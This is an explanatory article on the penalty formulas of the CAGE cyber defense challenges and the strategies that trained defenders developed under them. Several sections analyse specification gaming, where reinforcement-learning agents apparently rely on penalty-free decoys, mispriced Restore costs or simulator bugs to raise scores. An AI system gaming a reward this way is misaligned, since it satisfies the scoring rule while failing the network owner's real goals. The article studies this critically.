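# Scoring rules of the CAGE cyber defense challenges and the behaviors they rewarded

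## The four challenges and how a defender is scored

The CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges are four public competitions in autonomous network defense that ran between 2021 and 2024. Each entrant submits a program that defends a simulated computer network against a simulated attacker, and the organizers rank the programs by the penalties they collect. The working group behind the competitions is also called CAGE and belongs to The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), which *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes as a collaboration between the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

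TTCP says the group aims to help develop AI methods for cyber defense. According to TTCP's *Call for Submissions* (2021) for the first competition, the organizers also wanted AI researchers from outside the security field to work on the problem, so they built the security detail into a simulator that those researchers could pick up and use.

That simulator is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, and all four challenges run in it. It is open source and follows the OpenAI Gym interface, a standard set of calls through which a learning program sends an action and gets back the result. A simulator is almost unavoidable because a program that learns by trial and error makes many errors, and no owner would let it make them on a working network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning.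 Because the evidence that one could work comes, they write, almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds, it is important to know what a simulator's score measures.

### From an enterprise network to drones and back

Challenge 1 opened on 20 August 2021 and closed on 1 February 2022. The defender guarded a small enterprise network, with office machines, servers and a critical system behind them. In November 2021, the organizers added an action named Misinform, which lets the defender plant fake services. The organizers received four new submissions, and TTCP lists Team Mindrake as the winner.

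Challenge 2 kept the same kind of network and gave the defender a much longer list of actions. According to TTCP's *Call for Submissions* (2022), it opened on 1 April 2022, with a deadline of 11 July. Team CardiffUni won. TTCP later gave the number of entries as 20, but *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' own analysis, reports 18, of which they could evaluate 16. Outside researchers have studied Challenge 2 more than any other round, and most of the cases below come from it.

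Challenge 3 replaced the office setting with a group of drones that form their own network. Several defenders, acting at once, had to protect the drones' communications. TTCP's *Call for Submissions* (2022) for that round lists the dates as 30 September 2022 to 31 January 2023.

Challenge 4 returned to an enterprise network, this time one that supports military operations, with five defenders each responsible for a part of it. TTCP's *Call for Submissions* (2024) gives a release date of 20 February 2024 and a closing date of 10 May. During a development phase that ran until 29 March, the organizers fixed problems that participants reported. TTCP promised not to change the code after that unless absolutely necessary, so that everyone could train against a constant environment. As a result, a fault that nobody had noticed by the end of March would probably stay in the simulator for the whole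 competition.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, the program being trained, called the agent, receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in nearly all Challenge 2 entries it was a neural network. An episode is one simulated attack of fixed length. The training algorithm runs a very large number of episodes and keeps adjusting the policy to make choices that led to a higher total reward more likely.

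The challenges use colors for the parties: the defender is the blue agent, the attacker is the red agent, and simulated ordinary users are green agents. The defender's reward at each step is always zero or negative, so it is really a penalty. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the episode lasts *T* steps, then the score for the episode is

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ + … + *r*_T

and the best possible score is zero. In Challenge 2 the penalties fall on three things: machines under the attacker's full control, the defender's use of one costly action (Restore), and disruption of the critical server.

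The documentation for Challenge 2 explains that the network supports a factory and that the defender should keep it working. A human entrant can use that description to infer what the scoring rules leave out, but the training algorithm receives only the reward. If some harm to the factory carries no penalty, nothing in training pushes the policy away from it. If two harms carry the wrong relative penalties, training pushes the policy towards the wrong trade-off between them.

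The simulator came with the official reward, and the organizers ranked all entries on it. Entrants could train on a different reward or write the defender's rules by hand, but by default the training reward was also the competition score. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) observes that most simulators of this kind, and the prominent competitions, use one hand-built reward both to train agents and to evaluate them.

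A test normally gives some independent check on what training produced. Evaluation in a CAGE challenge runs fresh episodes, so it checks that a policy copes with new random events, but it does not check the penalties. Any mistake in the penalties affects both the policy learned in training and the score that policy receives, so a high score cannot show whether the penalties are right. Kiely and colleagues write that an agent which consistently obtains a higher reward has a more effective policy. That is true if the penalties match what the network's owner cares about.

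### The network of Challenge 2

The network has thirteen machines, or hosts, in three subnets (sections of a network with controlled traffic between them). The user subnet holds five hosts that are not critical. The enterprise subnet holds three servers that support the user hosts, plus a host the defender works from. The operational subnet holds three hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs to operate. Firewalls separate the subnets, so an attacker must go through the user subnet and then the enterprise subnet to reach the operational one.

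Each episode begins after the break-in. The attacker already has full control of one machine, User0, and the defender can never evict it from there. To take another machine and finally do damage, the attacker goes through five steps:

1. It discovers which hosts are on a subnet.
2. It discovers which services a particular host runs.
3. It exploits a weakness in one of those services. This usually gives user-level access, meaning limited control of the machine, though there is a small chance of getting full control straight away.
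4. It escalates its access to privileged (root or administrator) control.
5. It carries out Impact, which disrupts the operational server.

After a successful exploit, escalation always succeeds unless the defender removes the attacker first. A mild response is therefore often enough only for a short time.

At each step the defender chooses one action from this list.

| Action | Target | What it does |
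|---|---|---|
| Sleep | none | Nothing |
| Monitor | whole network | Gives a broad sweep for signs of attack |
| Analyse | one host | Gives a closer look at that host |
| Decoy (eight kinds) | one host | Sets up a fake service, on which an exploit fails; some kinds do not work on some hosts |
| Remove | one host | Ends user-level access, but fails against privileged access |
| Restore | one host | Resets the host to a clean state, which ends even privileged access, and incurs a penalty |

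On a real network, Restore would also interrupt whoever was using the machine. The penalty is there to represent that kind of cost.

Sleep and Monitor need no target. The other eleven actions (Analyse, Remove, Restore and the eight decoys) can each be applied to any of the thirteen hosts, which makes 2 + 11 × 13 = 145 possible actions. *Ask the Expert* (2026) gives 54 for Challenge 1 (2 + 4 × 13), which had a single Misinform action instead of the eight decoys. Most of the growth in the action list between the two rounds therefore comes from the added decoys.

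The defender sees much less than the simulator's full state. Its observation is 52 bits long, four for each host, and an attacker can be present on a machine without appearing in it, which is why the defender has an Analyse action. The defender loses time if it waits for certainty, but it may use Restore on a clean machine if it acts on suspicion.

### The attackers and the final score

Challenge 2 has three scripted attackers, none of which learns. B-line starts with some knowledge of the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no knowledge of the layout and tries to gain privileged access on each host in a subnet, one at a time, before moving to the next subnet. The third attacker, Sleep, has the same name as the action and does nothing.

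The organizers ran each defender against each attacker for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps). The final score is the sum of the average rewards for the nine combinations of attacker and episode length (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*).

Adding up the averages gives long episodes more weight because penalties accumulate over more steps. For the entry that Kiely and colleagues label Agent 1, the midpoints of the published intervals for the two active attackers add up to about −9 at 30 steps, −15 at 50 steps and −30 at 100 steps, so the 100-step episodes account for more than half of its total.

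The inactive attacker hardly affects the ranking, since almost every entry scored a perfect zero against it. The organizers included it to test whether a defender can tell that there is no threat. Kiely and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that the learned defenders could, but the evidence is weaker than that, because a defender facing an inactive attacker can only be penalized for using Restore. A policy that planted decoys at every step would also score zero.

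### Sensible play, wrong prices and broken software

Specification gaming is scoring well in a way that satisfies the written rule but not its purpose. It requires no intent to cheat. A training algorithm has no information about the purpose, so it does not select a policy that serves the purpose over one that earns the same reward without serving it.

In the CAGE challenges, the term does not fit every defender whose behavior looks odd. Such behavior can have at least three causes, which need different remedies.

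Some actions carry little penalty in the simulator because they do little harm in real life. Decoys are a fair example, at least in moderation. A fake service that no employee needs can waste an intruder's time and reveal the intruder, with little harm to the network. A defender that uses decoys often may be doing what a good administrator would do with the same tools. If so, the scoring doesn't need fixing, even if decoys make up most of the defender's actions.

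In other cases the simulator works as its designers intended, but its penalties are unrealistic. Claypoole and colleagues point to two examples in Challenge 2, where Restore carries a fixed penalty and decoys carry none. On a real network, resetting a server that a whole department relies on is far more disruptive than resetting an idle laptop, and somebody has to install and maintain every decoy. A policy optimized for the simulator's penalties breaks no rule and may be the best possible policy for the game as written. It would still be tuned to the wrong trade-offs for a real network, and the remedy is to change the reward.

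Other problems are software faults, where the simulator does something its designers did not intend. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports a number of them in the Challenge 2 code. One kind of decoy registers as another kind, and only certain types of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a compromised machine. Training does not distinguish faults from intended behavior, so if relying on a fault raises the reward, the policy will tend to rely on it. Emerson and colleagues think it likely that the faults influenced the defenders' strategies. That is a reasonable guess, but finding a fault in the code does not show that a defender used it. The remedy for these faults is to repair the simulator and leave the reward as it is.

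It is harder to distinguish sensible play from behavior caused by a badly set penalty, because that requires a judgment about real networks that no simulator can supply. Placing a few well-chosen decoys is good practice, but placing hundreds and replacing them at every opportunity might be an artifact of scoring that doesn't penalize them. One way to find out is to add a realistic penalty for decoys, retrain, and see how many the new policy still places. A suspected software fault can be tested by running the old policy in a repaired simulator and seeing whether its score drops.

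Kiely and colleagues charted how often various entries chose each type of action. They warn that two entries with nearly identical charts may be playing different strategies, because the charts leave out the situation in which each action was taken. A high count of Remove could come from a defender that responds quickly to real intrusions or from one that uses Remove on random machines because nothing discourages it.

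In the Challenge 4 instructions, TTCP reserves the right to remove an agent from the leaderboard if its makers broke with the spirit of the competition by "exploiting any mechanism" that gave them an unfair advantage over other entrants, and it promises to judge doubtful cases individually. Because the rule is about fairness between entrants, it would cover a team that tampered with the evaluation, and perhaps one that deliberately built its defender around a bug. It applies much less well to a badly chosen penalty, which affects every entrant equally and which agents will learn to exploit through ordinary training, even if their makers never intended it.

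## The penalties of Challenges 1 and 2, with worked sums

Four prices determine every score in Challenge 2. Kiely and colleagues set them out in a formula that applies at each time step:

*R* = −0.1(*h* − 1) − *s* − *b* − 10*i*

- *h* is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has privileged access.
- *s* is the number of servers on which the attacker has privileged access.
- *b* is 1 if the defender used Restore in this step, and 0 otherwise.
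- *i* is 1 if the attacker carried out Impact on the operational server in this step, and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary hosts are the user machines and the three operational hosts. The enterprise servers and the operational server carry the higher penalty, according to the developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a repaired version of the Challenge 2 simulator.

The "minus 1" excludes User0, the machine that the attacker holds from the start and the defender can never win back. Without the subtraction, every defender would lose 0.1 at every step, or 54 points over the nine trials that make up the final score. That is roughly as much as the winner lost in total. The ranking would stay the same, but a perfect defense would no longer score zero.

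Suppose a step ends with the attacker in full control of User0, two other user hosts and one enterprise server, and the defender has just restored a different machine. The reward is −0.1(3 − 1) − 1 − 1 − 0 = −2.2.

The formula has no penalty for user-level access. An attacker can have that access on every machine on the network, and the defender loses no points until the attacker escalates its privileges. These are the intended penalties, but in the released code some exploits failed to trigger them.

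The sources disagree about when the largest penalty, 10 points, applies. Kiely and colleagues say it applies in each step in which the attacker successfully executes Impact. According to the Alan Turing Institute guide, one successful Impact triggers the penalty, which then continues until the defender restores the server. McDonald (2023) modified the simulator's source code for his thesis, *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, and also ties the penalty to the attacker's use of Impact. His account gives some support to Kiely and colleagues, but these descriptions don't settle how the released code works.

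The question hardly matters against the scripted attackers, because they keep repeating Impact once they control the server. The defender loses 10 points a step on either account, and Restore is the way to stop it. The difference would matter against an attacker that disrupted the server once and then moved on to other machines. Under Kiely and colleagues' formula, the defender would then lose 10 points in total, whereas under the guide's version it would lose 10 points a step until it responded.

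### What Challenge 1 already had

Challenge 2 kept the penalties of Challenge 1. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024), which describes Team Mindrake's winning entry in Challenge 1, lists the same four: 0.1 for a host, 1 for a server, 1 for a Restore and 10 for disruption of the operational server. The network layout was also the same, as Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks note in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023). So were the two active attackers, B-line and Meander. The Challenge 1 defender could already create fake services with Misinform.

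Challenges 1 and 2 had the same penalties but produced different scores. Mindrake's published averages in Challenge 1 add up to −24.94. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, whose own entry finished second in Challenge 2, report in *Beyond CAGE* (2022) that Mindrake's researchers took third, fourth and fifth place in that round. They again used a controller that switches between specialized policies, but their totals were −57.05, −57.29 and −57.46. The penalties can't explain why the same group lost more than twice as many points. The larger list of actions in Challenge 2 and changes to the simulator may be part of the reason. Whatever the cause, totals from the two challenges can't be compared directly.

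### When a Restore pays for itself

In the simplest case, the attacker has full control of one machine and will go no further, and the machine will stay clean if the defender restores it. McDonald counts the attacker's footholds at the end of each step, so a Restore avoids the foothold penalty for the step in which the defender uses it.

Let *c* be the machine's penalty per step and *k* the number of steps left, including the current one. Leaving the intruder alone incurs a total penalty of *c* × *k*, and restoring incurs a penalty of 1. Restore therefore gives the smaller penalty when *k* is greater than 1/*c*. The table gives the net gain from a Restore, *c* × *k* − 1.

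| Steps left | User or operational host (0.1 a step) | Enterprise server (1 a step) | Operational server under Impact (11 a step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 0 | +10 |
| 5 | −0.5 | +4 | +54 |
| 10 | 0 | +9 | +109 |
| 20 | +1 | +19 | +219 |
| 50 | +4 | +49 | +549 |

A Restore on a user host takes ten steps to repay its cost. On an enterprise server it breaks even in the step in which the defender uses it, and every later step is profit. The operational server costs 11 a step because the charge for privileged access comes on top of the charge for Impact, so a Restore there pays at once. (If an Impact still goes through in the same step as the Restore, the saving of 10 begins one step later.)

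The first column depends heavily on the fixed end of the episode. In the last nine steps, a defender that restores a user host loses points overall, even if the machine stays clean. Nine steps are almost a third of a 30-step episode but less than a tenth of a 100-step one, so the same intrusion can be worth responding to in one trial and not in another. A real network has no last step, so an intruder whom the administrator ignores remains a problem.

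The standard observation contains 52 bits about the hosts and no clock, so a policy that receives only this observation cannot learn to stop restoring near the end of an episode. An entrant could write a program that counts the steps. Without a counter, training produces one compromise for the whole episode, which depends on the length of the training episodes because Restore is less worthwhile in shorter ones.

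The sums in the table also hold only if the machine stays clean, which is optimistic because the attacker can never lose User0. After a Restore, a persistent attacker may need only one step to exploit the machine again and another to escalate. In that case, the defender avoids the per-step penalty for two steps, the step of the Restore and the one after it. On a user host this saves 0.2 points, less than the 1-point penalty for the Restore. On an enterprise server it saves 2 points, a net gain of 1, which is much less than the table suggests.

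The most important omission is that the formula assigns small penalties to user hosts without accounting for their role as the attacker's way in. According to the Alan Turing Institute guide, the attacker reaches one enterprise server from User1 or User2, and another from User3 or User4. Either of these servers leads to a third enterprise server, which gives access to the operational server.

A defender that doesn't stop B-line eventually loses about 13 points a step. On an otherwise undefended network, a Restore that delays B-line by two steps can therefore save about 26 points, for a penalty of 1. The saving is much smaller if the defender would have caught the attacker further along the route anyway, and it disappears near the end of the episode, when the attacker no longer has time to reach the critical server.

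The 0.1 penalty is therefore a poor measure of how much a user host matters to the defender. A training algorithm can learn this because it maximizes the total score over the whole episode, but what it learns is specific to how these attackers move. If an attacker stayed on the user hosts and read the employees' files, then according to the formula, a defender with ten steps left would be right to do nothing.

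Decoy, Remove and Analyse carry no penalty, but the defender can take only one action per step, so choosing one of them means forgoing another action. Planting a decoy elsewhere when an intruder is about to take full control of an enterprise server can easily lose the defender a point. The defender gives up nothing by planting one when nothing urgent is happening. Under the formula, the defender has no reason to prefer Sleep to a harmless unpenalized action, however small the benefit, and the leading teams' policies used unpenalized actions heavily.

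### How nine averages became a ranking

The final score in Challenge 2 is the sum of nine average scores. Foley and Highnam write that the organizers of Challenge 1 took the mean of the nine instead, which would not change the ranking.

Kiely and colleagues publish a 95 percent confidence interval for each trial against an active attacker. The midpoints of those intervals give these approximate totals for four of the top five entries in Challenge 2.

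| Entry | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (winner) | −9.1 | −15.1 | −30.4 | −54.6 |
| Agent 2 | −9.9 | −16.2 | −30.8 | −56.9 |
| Agent 3 | −10.3 | −16.3 | −30.4 | −57.1 |
| Agent 5 | −10.6 | −16.6 | −30.2 | −57.4 |

Agent 1, the winner, finished about 2.5 points ahead of Agent 3 and gained nearly all of that lead in the shorter trials, even though the 100-step trials make up 56 percent of its total. In the 100-step trials, Agent 5 was level with Agent 1 or very slightly better.

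Lower in the table, the long trials did decide places. One of Wolk and colleagues' entries, which finished fourteenth, scored −120.15 in their own test, and nearly half of that loss came from one trial, the 100-step games against Meander. In the 100-step games against B-line, it lost 17.72 points, close to the 17.04 their tenth-placed entry lost.

Adding up the scores against each attacker also penalizes policies trained against only one. Foley and Highnam's policy trained only against B-line lost 10.80 points to B-line and 61.05 to Meander. Their policy trained only against Meander lost 7.06 to Meander and 38.52 to B-line. Their controller, which chose between the two policies at each step, lost 11.01 and 5.84.

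If the errors in the six trials are independent, each leading total is uncertain by roughly half a point. In that case, the winner's lead is real, but the order from second to fifth place could be luck. Wolk and colleagues found that their results varied considerably with the random seed, which is another reason to give that order little weight.

The winner's lead over Agent 2 is also small in practical terms. It is 2.4 points over six average episodes, or 0.4 points per episode, which equals the penalty for one user host being under the attacker's full control for four steps.

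An average penalty can also be low even if a few episodes go very badly. Foley and Highnam conclude that on average the operational server was never compromised in Challenge 1, because their average penalties were all smaller than the 10 points for one step of disruption. This doesn't follow. Ten steps of disruption carry a penalty of about 110 points, counting the attacker's access to the server. If that happened in one episode out of fifty, it would add only 2.2 points to the average penalty, which is small enough to fit within Mindrake's average score of −8.09 against B-line at 100 steps. There may have been no such episodes, but the average can't rule them out. A factory owner would probably want to know how often production stops as well as the average penalty.

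### What simple defenders scored

The organizers published scores for four simple defenders, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce. One always chooses Sleep, one picks actions at random, and one responds to alerts using only Restore. The fourth is a neural network trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that most entrants also used. The last column of the table is the published total minus the scores from the six trials against active attackers.

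| Defender | Total | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 100 steps | No attack, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sleep | −3,112.20 | −1,134.03 | −39.31 | −972.43 | 0 |
| Random | −2,015.61 | −726.92 | −33.43 | −566.41 | −16.20 |
| Restore on alert | −823.89 | −184.34 | −44.29 | −192.63 | −165.50 |
| Trained PPO | −95.47 | −30.19 | −7.31 | −22.21 | −0.05 |

The sleeping defender's scores can be used to check the formula. Against B-line it lost 480.17 points in 50 steps and 1,134.03 in 100 steps, or 13.08 points per additional step. By then B-line typically has full control of one user host, two enterprise servers and the operational server, and repeats Impact. The formula gives 0.1 for the user host, 3 for the three servers and 10 for Impact, a total of 13.1 per step. The close match confirms that the penalties for access recur at every step instead of applying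 only once, at the break-in. It can't settle the dispute about Impact, because repeating the action produces the same loss on either account.

The random defender provides a second check. It has 145 possible actions, 13 of which are Restores. With no attacker present, only Restore can lose points. The three no-attack trials total 180 steps, so the expected loss is 180 × 13/145, or about 16.1 points. The actual loss was 16.2.

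Even with no attacker, the restoring defender lost 165.5 points over those same 180 steps, so it was resetting a machine in about nine steps out of ten. The simulated users set off false alarms, and a rule that answers alerts with Restore cannot distinguish these from an intrusion. This is the clearest case for the Restore penalty. If resetting had no penalty, this rule would get a perfect score on a quiet network while constantly interrupting the people who work there.

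In the 30-step trial against Meander, restoring on alert scored worse than doing nothing. Meander rarely gets as far as disrupting the critical server in 30 steps, so a defender that did nothing lost only 39.31 points. By 50 steps, its loss had risen to 267.60.

PPO with no special design removed about 97 percent of the sleeping defender's losses. Entries that beat it could improve only on the remaining 95 points of loss, and the winner avoided about 41 of those. Beating the restoring rule is weak evidence of skill, since no competent administrator would reset a machine at every alarm. None of the four baselines resembles an experienced human working with the same tools, so the scores don't show how far the trained defenders are from human performance.

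### How close the leaders came to the best possible score

No defender can expect to score zero against an active attacker, because some exploits give the attacker full control immediately, before the defender can use Remove. In the trials against B-line and Meander, the winner lost about 0.15 points per step, equivalent to the penalty for one Restore every six or seven steps.

Wolk and colleagues trained a defender that had no false or missing alerts and was told which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, almost exactly the same as the winner, which had neither advantage. That score is not a strict upper limit, because they used mostly default training settings, and two of their own ordinary entries scored higher against B-line.

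A planning method from *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) offers a more principled comparison. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler built a mathematical model of Challenge 2 from its source code and proved that the model has an optimal defender strategy. At each step, their program estimates the hidden state of the network from what it has observed so far, then searches through possible sequences of actions and their consequences, rather than following a fixed policy learned in advance. It uses a map of cause and effect in the network to skip combinations of actions that cannot be part of an optimal strategy.

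Hammar and colleagues prove that the program's choices converge to the optimal strategy as it searches longer. In their tests, with less than 15 seconds of search, it performed at least as well as the best of the trained defenders, including the method that won the competition. If the leading entries had been far below the optimum, a search of this kind should have beaten them by a large margin.

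The proof assumes unlimited search time and applies to the researchers' model of the game, so it doesn't guarantee that a 15-second search is optimal in the simulator itself. Bates and colleagues also record two bug fixes to the simulator in August 2022, after the competition, so scores in later papers may come from a slightly different game. Still, the results for the planner and the defender with perfect information both suggest that the top entries had little left to gain under these penalties.

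Different strategies can score almost equally well under these penalties. Kiely and colleagues found that the three best entries used very different mixes of actions, yet their totals were within about 3 points of each other.

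## Free decoys: the Challenge 2 defenders that mostly set traps

The second- and third-placed entries in Challenge 2 relied heavily on decoys. Kiely and colleagues, who call them Agent 2 and Agent 3, contrast them with the winner, which planted far fewer and mostly searched for intruders and removed them. The lack of a penalty for planting decoys may partly explain why these two entries planted so many. Decoys also work very well in this simulator, largely because of how the scripted attackers choose their exploits.

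### How a decoy stops an exploit

An exploit aimed at a decoy fails, so the attacker has to try again, and the attempt reveals the attacker to the defender. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that a triggered decoy changes the bits in the defender's observation that mark a host as exploited.

Kiely and colleagues call decoys an effective countermeasure because the defender spends one step setting a decoy, while the attacker usually needs at least two to find out that the service is fake. This delay can save as many points as a well-timed Restore, without Restore's penalty.

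The fixed length of the episodes makes delay even more valuable. A defender that does nothing loses 218.65 points to B-line in 30 steps, which is about 17 steps of damage at the full rate. Decoys that waste about 17 of B-line's steps would therefore keep it away from the operational server until the episode ends, even if the defender never evicted it. At two steps per decoy, that takes eight or nine decoys. On a real network, delay helps only if someone uses the time to remove the intruder.

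The defender has to plant a decoy at least one step before the exploit, because both sides act at once and, according to the Alan Turing Institute guide, a decoy planted in the same step doesn't stop the exploit. The defender always sees a scan, but B-line exploits a host right after scanning it, so a decoy planted in response to the scan comes too late. (Meander may give more warning, because it prefers scanning hosts to exploiting them.) Against B-line, the defender has to plant decoys before any sign of trouble on the host, and in a chart of actions, this looks the same as planting them out of habit.

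### Why some decoys are worth more than others

When a host offers several services, the attacker chooses among the possible exploits in a fixed order of preference set in the simulator's code. Each exploit has a number, and a decoy has the number of the exploit it attracts. For example, a fake FTP (file transfer) server has 7, and a fake SSH (remote login) server has 0.1.

The table assumes that the attacker tries exploits with higher numbers first, although according to a note in the Alan Turing Institute guide, lower numbers take priority. The guide's own lists of exploits run from the highest number down, and the trained defenders' behavior makes sense only in that order. If low numbers came first, the attacker would try the real SSH service before anything else on every enterprise and operational machine, and no available decoy would distract it.

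| Host | Attacker's first choice among real services | Decoys it prefers to that | Decoys it ranks lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| User1 | FTP (7) | None | Tomcat (4), Apache (3), Smss (2), Svchost (1) |
| User2 | EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing (2) | Femitter (7), Tomcat (4), Apache (3) | SSHD (0.1) |
| User3 | Haraka mail server (6) | Vsftpd (7) | SSHD (0.1) |
| User4 | Haraka mail server (6) | Vsftpd (7) | None |
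| Enterprise server 0 | SSH (0.1) | Vsftpd (7), Haraka (6), Tomcat (4), Apache (3) | None |
| Enterprise server 1 | Secure web server (4) | Femitter (7) | None |
| Enterprise server 2 | SSH (0.1) | Femitter (7) | None |
| Operational hosts and operational server | SSH (0.1) | Vsftpd (7), Haraka (6), Tomcat (4), Apache (3) | None |

Decoys do little on User1 because the attacker prefers the real FTP server there to any fake service the defender can offer. On enterprise servers 1 and 2, real services already occupy most of the ports, and Femitter, a fake FTP server, is the only decoy that works. The attacker prefers Femitter to any other service, and a Femitter decoy on enterprise server 2 is in its path because every route to the operational server passes through that machine.

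The defender has 145 actions, and 104 of them plant a decoy (eight kinds on thirteen hosts). According to the guide's list, only 33 of these work on hosts where the defender can act. The rest waste a step, and a policy has to learn which ones they are by trial and error. These figures are for the repaired simulator. In the released version, the Vsftpd decoy registered as an Apache decoy, which would have made it less attractive on User3 and User4.

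### The second-placed ensemble

Wolk and colleagues at Apple built Agent 2. They trained 37 neural networks with PPO, using different settings and different mixes of B-line and Meander, and grouped them into five ensembles. At each step, the networks in an ensemble vote on an action, and the networks' earlier test scores decide ties. The five ensembles then vote among themselves.

Nothing in this design favors decoys. The preference came from votes among separately trained networks, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all the networks were trained in the same simulator, so they would share any preference it produced.

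Agent 2 concentrated on four kinds of decoy. Against B-line it planted many Femitter decoys, while against Meander it spread its decoys across more kinds and used Restore more often. Kiely and colleagues think a few highly successful kinds are enough against B-line because it persists with a fixed plan, while Meander explores more widely and so calls for a wider range of traps.

The list of working decoys suggests a more specific reason. Femitter works on only three hosts that the defender can protect, and two of them are enterprise servers that B-line may need. Meander also attacks enterprise server 0 and the operational hosts, where Femitter isn't available, so a policy that set only Femitter decoys would leave those hosts without any.

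In the 100-step trials, Agent 2 lost about 11.4 points against B-line, while the winner lost 13.8. Against Meander, Agent 2 lost 19.4 and the winner lost 16.6. The decoy-heavy policy therefore did better than the winner only against B-line, whose next move is easier to predict. The two entries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of that advantage came from the decoys.

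Wolk and colleagues had earlier reported that their own agents' mix of actions gave no particular insight. Kiely and colleagues learned more by separating the actions by attacker, because agents used decoys quite differently against B-line and Meander, and an average over the two would have hidden the difference.

### Mindrake's specialists

Agent 3 came from Mindrake's researchers. Like their Challenge 1 entry, it has a specialized policy for each attacker, but Foley and colleagues describe a new controller that chooses between the policies.

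On the fourth step, the controller decides which attacker it is facing. One version classifies the attacker as Meander if it has scanned two different hosts by then. Another version learns to make the same distinction from the sequence of observations. Both identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes, whereas the Challenge 1 design never identified Meander when it had to decide on the fourth step. The new defender could therefore choose its traps for a known opponent for almost the whole episode.

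According to Kiely and colleagues, Agent 3 used six kinds of decoy to Agent 2's four. (They count seven kinds at this point, although their own list of actions has eight.)

Foley and colleagues point out that when an exploit fails, the defender can't tell which one the attacker tried. If it knew that the attacker favored a particular exploit, they write, it could place decoys on the targeted service. In Challenge 2, the attacker's order of preference is the same in every episode, so over millions of training steps a policy can learn which decoys lead to a higher reward on which hosts, even without observing that order.

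Such knowledge may not carry over to another opponent. In 100-step episodes, the steadier of Mindrake's two B-line specialists lost an average of 12.95 points to B-line and 269.64 to Meander. The Meander specialist lost 17.71 to Meander and 24.91 to B-line, so its broader training transferred much better. Foley and colleagues don't trace the B-line specialist's heavy losses to its decoys, but one would expect such losses from a defender that had prepared for a single route through the network.

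Mindrake's defenders did more than set traps. Foley and colleagues tested what the policies depended on by hiding parts of the observation. When they hid the information about the attacker's access to each host, the Meander specialist's average score fell to −781.23. Hiding the record of scans had a much smaller effect, with an average of −44.70. The large drop without access information suggests that the specialist could not succeed by planting decoys blindly. Claypoole and colleagues, who also studied Mindrake's entry, found that defenders generally cleared an intrusion within one or two steps of the exploit.

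Foley and colleagues ran these tests partly to find out whether their agents were defending the network or scoring well by some unintended means. They reasonably take the importance of the access information as a sign that the agents had learned to remove intruders. But their test can't detect a badly set penalty, because a policy would also pass if it evicted every intruder promptly and filled every quiet step with decoys, which carry no penalty.

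### What the decoys achieved

Claypoole and colleagues measured the effect of decoys on exploits directly and found that decoys blocked up to 94 percent of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access immediately. Exploits that gave only user-level access often became more common instead.

Under the Challenge 2 penalties, the decoy can improve the score even if the attacker gets into the machine just as often as before, because it replaces penalized access with access that carries no penalty. The network's owner also gains something, because an intruder with limited access can do less. But an owner would probably see some harm in a user-level intrusion, which the formula treats as harmless.

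Later work on learned decoy placement reports a much larger effect on the total score. In *PPO-based Agent Training for Adaptive Decoy Deployment in Cyber Defense*, Zhong, Gao and Kunz trained one defender against B-line and another against Meander in CybORG, and compared them with an otherwise identical agent that could not plant decoys. The scores below follow the competition's formula but are not directly comparable with the leaderboard, because the setup was smaller, with ten hosts and 36 actions.

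| Steps | B-line, with decoys | B-line, without | Meander, with decoys | Meander, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −5.35 | −68.07 | −5.54 | −33.07 |
| 50 | −12.96 | −110.61 | −8.82 | −80.34 |
| 100 | −36.89 | −186.99 | −16.47 | −194.89 |

The gap is huge, but it probably exaggerates the value of decoys. At 100 steps, the agent without decoys scored slightly worse than the organizers' simple rule that restores a machine at every alert. A well-trained defender should easily beat that rule using Analyse, Remove and a more selective Restore. The comparison shows that this agent depended on its decoys, but not how well a defender designed to work without decoys could score.

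Zhong and colleagues also found that against B-line, 42 percent of the decoys were on the critical server, 31 percent at the chokepoints between subnets, and 10 percent on ordinary workstations. Against Meander, the critical server had 18 percent, the chokepoints 22 percent, and the workstations 37 percent. The decoys were concentrated against B-line, which follows a fixed route, and scattered against Meander, which explores. Agent 2 showed the same contrast, but in the kind of decoy rather than its placement.

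Their defender nevertheless did poorly against B-line in long episodes. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off, since spreading decoys widely leaves the chokepoints under-protected. That explanation doesn't fit their own figures very well, because they trained separately for each attacker, and against B-line the defender already placed almost three quarters of its decoys on the critical server and at the chokepoints.

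### Were decoys popular because they were free?

In Challenge 2, decoys carried no scoring penalty, they strongly affected the attacker, and the attacker kept trying exploits on fake services. Each of these would encourage a policy to plant many decoys. All three applied to every entrant, so the competition data alone cannot separate their effects. Isolating the effect of the missing penalty would require adding one and keeping everything else the same.

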